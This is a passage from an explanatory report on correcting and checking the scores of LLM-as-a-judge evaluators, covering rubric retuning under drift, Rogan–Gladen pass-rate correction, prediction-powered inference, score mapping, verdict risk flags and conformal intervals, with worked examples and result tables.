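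Plain-text instructions also achieved some of the improvement. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B's alpha for toxicity was −0.54, partly because it scored in the wrong direction (a 5 meant that a reply was not toxic). The longer guideline written for the human raters raised its alpha to 0.64 and Qwen 3.5 9B's from −0.40 to 0.76, but had mixed effects on the other two criteria. Trying the raters' own instructions is therefore a sensible first step, and people can read and correct them, which they can't do with 32 lists of numbers.

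Even a rubric that passes a held-out test may fail when the texts change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested this with streams of 500 replies from the same benchmark. Each judge started with a G-Eval prompt, which an optimiser retuned six times using only replies the judge had already scored, so every reply was new to the judge when it arrived. After reply 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human ratings. The table shows how much retuning lowered the average error on one type of stream, compared with the original G-Eval prompt.

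| Reduction in error, % | Just before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubric | 54.3 | −8.4 | −3.9 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, new instructions and examples | 50.6 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, new rubric | 59.2 | −11.0 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B, new examples only | 39.7 | 39.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

The new rubrics more than halved the error before the change but did worse than the untuned prompt after it, probably because they had partly steered the judge towards the scores that were common. If most human ratings are low, a rubric that pushes every score down will reduce the average error without helping the judge tell good replies from bad ones. Kleinkop and colleagues say the results are consistent with this kind of specialisation but do not prove it. Each figure is also the median of only three streams.

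Gemma's chosen examples gave a smaller but much steadier improvement. That steadiness may matter more than the lowest error on the current ratings to a developer who expects the texts to change.

Faster retuning also helped. When Kleinkop and colleagues updated GPT-5.4 nano's rubric as soon as the model's average error over 20 replies reached 0.4 points, its error over the whole stream was 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But they had a human rating for every reply immediately, and a developer with that many ratings would have little need for a language-model judge.

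## Correcting scores and flagging doubtful ones with human labels

Instead of tuning the rubric, a researcher can have people label a sample of the texts and use the differences between their labels and the judge's scores to correct the results. Some corrections apply only to an average, such as the share of answers that pass. Other methods change individual scores or flag verdicts that a person should check.

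### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that passes or fails answers can fail good answers and pass bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both errors with a 1978 formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen devised to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Take a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge's expected pass rate p is

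p = 0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6 × θ

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − 0.3) / 0.6

If the judge passes 60% of one model's answers and 72% of another's, the true shares are 50% and 70%, so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points. The 0.6 in the formula is the difference between the judge's two pass rates, 0.9 and 0.3, and is known as Youden's J. The measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by J.

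This judge's pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers deserve to pass and too low when more than 75% do. At exactly 75%, the pass rate is right because the judge wrongly fails 7.5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 7.5%.

The judge's two pass rates are themselves estimates from human-labelled answers, so the confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. If a is the pass rate for good answers and b the rate for bad ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

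variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of answers graded only by the judge, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled bad and good answers. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the first model's corrected share is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 10.3 points. About three quarters of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample, so even judging an unlimited number of answers would only reduce the margin to 8.9 points.

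An interval around the uncorrected pass rate would run from 57% to 63%, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues' simulations of a judge with these error rates, the corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

Researchers can narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. The best ratio is approximately

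m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(b / (1 − a))

When the pass rate is 60%, the rule divides 200 labels into 107 bad answers and 93 good ones, close to an even split. When only 20% of answers are good, the pass rate is 42% and the rule gives 141 bad answers and 59 good ones, which cuts the margin from 13.2 points to 11.6. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest first labelling ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates. But nobody knows which answers are good until people have labelled them, so the rule is most useful when the answers already have labels.

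The same method works for ratings, but it requires many more error rates. A five-point scale has 20, because the judge can mistake each of the five true scores for any of the other four. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, 250 of 1,000 papers deserved a "weak accept". The simulated judge gave that grade to 312 on average, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. But the correction also made the estimate less stable, raising its standard error from 2.4 papers to 11.8.

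### When human labels alone do better

Researchers could also use the 200 human labels to measure the share of good answers directly. In the example, this gives a margin of error of 6.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the corrected judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is more precise than the human labels alone, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be more than about 85% accurate. At 90%, the corrected judge is more precise when the true share of good answers is between 17% and 83%.

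Seven judges were tested on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None was accurate enough to pass, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did pass on AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers. On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' estimated win rates, but the intervals around those estimates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

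### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes fuller use of the human labels. For ratings, the estimate is

judge's mean on all texts + mean of (human rating − judge's score) on the labelled sample

For example, suppose a judge gives 10,000 replies an average score of 3.90. People rate a random 200 of those replies and average 3.55, while the judge averaged 3.95 on the same 200. The human ratings are 0.40 lower on average, so the corrected mean for all 10,000 replies is 3.90 − 0.40 = 3.50.

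The precision of the corrected average depends on how much the gap between judge and human scores varies from text to text, not on how large the gap is. If a judge always scored exactly one point too high, a few labels would be enough to correct it fully. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.7, using the judge lowers the standard error with 200 labels from 0.07 to 0.05. Reaching 0.05 without the judge would take about 400 labels.

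If the gaps vary more than the ratings do, adding the judge makes the estimate worse. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

human mean on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's mean on other texts − judge's mean on the labelled sample)

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings. With many judged texts, the best weight reduces the variance of this human-only estimate by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 0.5, roughly what G-Eval reached on SummEval, reduces the variance by 25%, as much as collecting a third more human labels would. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as having about five times as many human labels would.

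In the pass/fail example, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Expected estimate, % | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 3.0 |
| Error-rate correction | 50 | 10.3 |
| Human labels alone | 50 | 6.9 |
| PPI++ | 50 | 5.7 |

The error-rate correction has the widest margin of error because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors. It does not use the share of good answers among the labelled ones, which is itself an estimate of θ. That share does not help if the labelled answers come from another model or dataset, but the error-rate correction can still work in those cases.

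*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of them. If the two verdicts were equally common, and the two kinds of error were too, adding its verdicts would improve the estimate only as much as collecting about 15% more human labels. The paper therefore filters the verdicts with a classifier trained to predict where the judge and people will agree.

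### Comparing two models with one correction

Error rates measured on one model's answers can be safely reused for other models only if the judge errs at the same rates on their answers. If a second model's mistakes are harder to spot, the judge in the example might pass 45% of its bad answers instead of 30%. If half of each model's answers are good, the judge passes 60% of the first model's answers and 67.5% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 50% and 62.5%, which widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 12.5.

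Fiedler found this problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy.

| Gemma's lead, points | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error-rate correction, shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error-rate correction, separate for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
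| PPI++, separate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put the weaker model far ahead, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than chance. Separate corrections avoided this confident error, but their interval of −64 to +53 was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ identified the better model, although its interval of +6 to +24 did not contain the true lead. An unrepresentative sample of labelled questions could explain this, since PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels when the judge is weak.

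Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that did not exist.

### Mapping individual scores onto the human scale

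Prediction-powered inference corrects the mean score of a set but doesn't change the individual scores. A developer who shows scores for individual texts may also want to convert each one to the score people would typically give, for example by changing a strict judge's 3 to 3.7.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared two such translations. The first is a straight line:

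predicted rating = α + β × judge's score

The intercept α corrects for a judge that is too strict or too lenient, and the slope β for one that uses too little or too much of the scale. The line fitted to 100 labelled texts had α = 1.10 and β = 0.86, so a judge's score of 3 became 3.68. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that α is probably near 0 and β near 1, then updates both with the labels. It can also use information from other rubrics when one has few labels, though Morandi tested only one rubric.

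The second translation uses a small neural network that moves each score gradually to its corrected value. It can follow almost any smooth curve, including one that raises middling scores more than high ones. These are the results on 200 other texts:

| Correction | Labels | Error in the mean | Average error per text | Pearson's r | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
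| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural | 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the corrected scores and the reference ratings have identical distributions. It is a separate test from the others because a correction that gave every text the average rating would have no error in the mean but reproduce none of the variation.

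The straight-line correction stopped improving after 100 labels, while the neural method kept improving. But even with fifteen times as many labels, the neural method's average error was only 0.04 points lower than the line's. The experiment's design also favoured the neural method, because Morandi created the judge's scores with a formula that included a bend no straight line can fit. The reference ratings came from GPT-4, not people, and the neural results come from a single run.

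Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested corrections on real judges and human ratings. Their preferred method, quantile matching, is an old technique for putting two exams on the same scale. It replaces each judge's score with the human score at the same percentile. An invented example shows how it works:

| Score | Judge's scores, % | Human ratings, % | Judge, running total | Human, running total |
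|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The judge's running total reaches 10% at a score of 3, and the human total reaches 10% at 2, so every 3 becomes a 2. The 4s and 5s stay the same because the human total first reaches 70% at 4 and 100% at 5. The judge's average falls from 4.2 to 4.1, still well above the human average of 3.7, because the method cannot turn only some of the judge's many 4s into 3s. A variant uses more detail by taking the judge's whole score distribution for each text.

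Across five datasets and four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, quantile matching cut the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of scores that exactly matched the human rating from about 42% to 55%. It ranked first among 17 methods, ahead of a Bayesian and a neural correction, but two others came within 0.01 points of its median error. Its advantage was clearer in reproducing the distribution of human ratings.

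Each method suits a different kind of error and amount of data:

| Method | What it can fix | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Strictness, leniency, a compressed or stretched scale | 50 to 100 |
| Neural | The same, plus errors that vary along the scale | 1,000 or more |
| Quantile matching | An overall distribution unlike that of human ratings | 100 to 200 |

The figures for quantile matching come from Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, who tested when to stop collecting labels across many methods. Stopping at 100 labels typically left a method's error about 9% above the lowest it ever reached, and stopping at 200 left it 5% to 6% above. These fixed limits did better than five stopping rules that were more elaborate.

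Correction did not improve the ranking of texts. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. If the judge gives a 4 to one answer and a 3 to another that people prefer, a rule that never places a higher score below a lower one will leave the answers in the wrong order or, at best, tied. The neural method's higher Pearson correlation in Morandi's test does not contradict this, because straightening a curved relationship raises Pearson's r without changing the order.

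This also limits how much correction can help cheap judges. On average, correction closed 84% of the gap in error between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5, leaving a gap of 0.023 points. But the smaller judge's scores still rank texts much as they did before. For the very small Qwen3.5-2B, the gap to GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197 points, perhaps because up to 20% of its outputs were unreadable.

### Flagging individual verdicts

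Even when corrected scores are right on average, some individual verdicts will be badly wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which of a panel's majority verdicts are likely to be wrong. In their fullest test, five open models judged pairs of answers. Each model saw every pair in both orders with each of three rubrics, so every pair had 30 verdicts.

The standard rubric instructed the judge to choose the better answer. The strict one counted any material error as a reason to reject an answer, and the third instructed the judge to check first whether each answer had its facts right and followed the instructions. One task was to write an eight-character password, and one of the two candidate passwords had ten characters.

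The researchers read each judge's probability for its verdict and fitted a statistical model to these probabilities. The model separates the panel's shared preference from each judge's habits and from the typical effect of each order and rubric. It produces three warning signs:

- **Uncertainty:** the panel's average preference is close to 50:50.
- **Mismatch:** a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict.
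- **Sensitivity:** a different order or rubric would be expected to move the probabilities a lot.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the combined risk is

risk = 1 − ∛[(1 − uncertainty) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity)]

In one case, the panel split three to two and chose the wrong answer. The percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, which give a risk of 0.794. In another, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer, so a vote count would have shown no doubt, but sensitivity was at the very top of its range and raised the risk to 0.967.

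The sensitivity measure applies the average effect of each order and rubric to the estimated preference for a pair. It doesn't count how often the verdict on that pair changed, so those changes affect it only indirectly.

The table shows the error rate for all majority verdicts and for the half with the lowest risk. The middle column uses a simpler measure, how close the judges' average probability is to 50:50.

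| Wrong verdicts, % | All | Safest half, simple measure | Safest half, combined risk | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 | 3,465 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 4,000 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5,617 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 83 |
| LLMEval² (paired answers) | 21.0 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 40 |

The combined risk was the better measure on every dataset, but often only slightly. Only LLMBar and LLMEval² had the full set of orders and rubrics, and the improvement was about two items per test on LLMBar and less than one on LLMEval². For HaluEval and MMLU, the researchers had only one version of each request and left out the sensitivity measure. The evidence for varying the rubric is therefore still limited.

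The better evidence comes from a test in which Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts where exactly the same judges had voted for each side, so vote counts could not separate them. The wrong verdict had the higher risk 69.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best simpler measure and 50% expected by chance.

Calculating the risk requires no human labels, but a developer who wants to accept low-risk verdicts automatically has to label some of them to find out how often they are wrong. The half of the verdicts with the lowest risk was wrong 6.2% of the time on one dataset and 23.8% on another.

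### Prediction intervals from score probabilities

For ratings, a developer can attach a range to each score. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, build these ranges with conformal prediction, which turns past errors into an interval for the next case. In its simplest form:

1. The judge scores each human-rated text, and a program records the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5.
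2. A prediction rule turns those probabilities into an expected human rating.
3. The program measures how far each prediction is from the actual rating and sorts the errors.
4. For a 90% interval, it takes an error near the 90th percentile and adds and subtracts it from each new prediction.

With 99 labelled texts, the program uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 and the prediction for a new text is 3.6, the interval is 2.8 to 4.4. More advanced versions widen the interval for texts whose probabilities suggest more doubt.

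Sheng and colleagues applied nine versions to G-Eval's scores on SummEval, using half the summaries to build the intervals and half to test them. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and the version they preferred, the results were:

| Criterion | Average width, points | Ratings inside the interval, % | Spearman's ρ of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 0.69 | 90.9 | 0.455 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4 | 0.330 |
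| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7 | 0.546 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6 | 0.512 |

The scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so a typical coherence interval covers about two thirds of it and is of little use for judging a single summary. The judge's rankings were worst on consistency and fluency, so the narrow intervals for those two criteria do not show that it judges them better. If people give nearly every text the same rating, a program can predict the next rating closely without telling good texts from bad.

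The middle of the interval can serve as a corrected score. For fluency, it cut the average error from 1.98 points to 0.49. The large initial error may come from the 1-to-3 scale in G-Eval's released fluency prompt. For coherence, the midpoints ranked summaries better than G-Eval's weighted score with two of the three judges. With Qwen2.5-72B, Spearman's ρ rose from 0.539 to 0.603. The ranking can change because the prediction rule uses all five probabilities, so two texts with the same weighted score can get different predictions.

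The 90% guarantee holds only if the labelled and new texts are exchangeable, like random draws from one pool. The random split put summaries of the same SummEval article in both halves, so coverage might be lower for new articles. On four smaller sets of reasoning problems, the preferred version's intervals contained only about 85% of the ratings. Sheng and colleagues suggest that about 100 labelled examples were too few. In theory the guarantee holds for small samples too, so their procedure may not have met all of the guarantee's conditions.

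The guarantee also holds on average across texts, not for each kind of text. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, built the same intervals for models that judge answers about images. After they rounded the intervals to whole scores, 98.1% of all human ratings fell inside, but only 88.9% of the ratings of 1 did, because the judge scored bad answers too high.

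The width varied by task. With the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, it averaged 2.08 points for questions about aesthetics and 3.50 for infographics. The judge's scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on questions about charts (0.507), but the width there was 3.08. On such a task, the judge may be useful for ranking answers even though its individual scores are unreliable. On a set of image captions with several human raters each, the width averaged only 0.68. The cleaner ratings and the simpler task could both explain the difference.

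### Changes that invalidate a correction

Every correction carries something over from the labelled texts to the new ones, and it fails if that thing changes.

| Method | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | The judge's pass rates for good answers and for bad answers |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human ratings and the judge's scores |
| Score mapping | The human rating that corresponds to each judge's score |
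| Prediction intervals | The mix of texts and the pattern of errors |

A change in the share of good answers biases prediction-powered inference but not the error-rate correction. When half the answers are good, the judge in the first example passes 60%, so the average gap is −10 points. If 70% of the answers in a later set are good, the judge passes 72%. Applying the old gap gives 62%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and recommend their method partly for this reason.

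Their method still fails if the judge's errors change, as they did between Gemma and Qwen. Longer or more polished answers could also change the errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which requires enough labels in each group.

A new judge or a reworded prompt also invalidates the old correction, but the human labels remain valid, so the researcher only has to run the new judge or prompt on the same labelled texts and recalculate. Evaluating a new model takes more work, because PPI++ requires human labels for that model's own answers, and the error-rate correction requires some to check that the judge's error rates have not changed.

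A new task usually needs its own correction too. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen found that no method reached their target error on BiGGen Bench, which has a different rubric for every item. They conclude that a single correction cannot work for such varied tasks. But the target was the same for all five datasets, so the methods may have missed it because BiGGen Bench is harder to score.

Judges and human raters can also drift without anyone changing the set-up. Morandi recommends monitoring the slope β. If β is probably below about 0.3, the judge's scores are almost unrelated to human ratings, and the developer should examine the prompt instead of correcting the scores further. People must keep labelling new texts for this check to work.

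If people label only the verdicts that a risk score flags, the sample will contain far more errors than the whole set, and a correction based on it will be wrong. Public leaderboards have a similar problem when they use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most versions of prediction-powered inference do not account for this, and proposes one that does. A simpler precaution is to label a small random sample alongside the flagged cases and use only the random sample for the correction.
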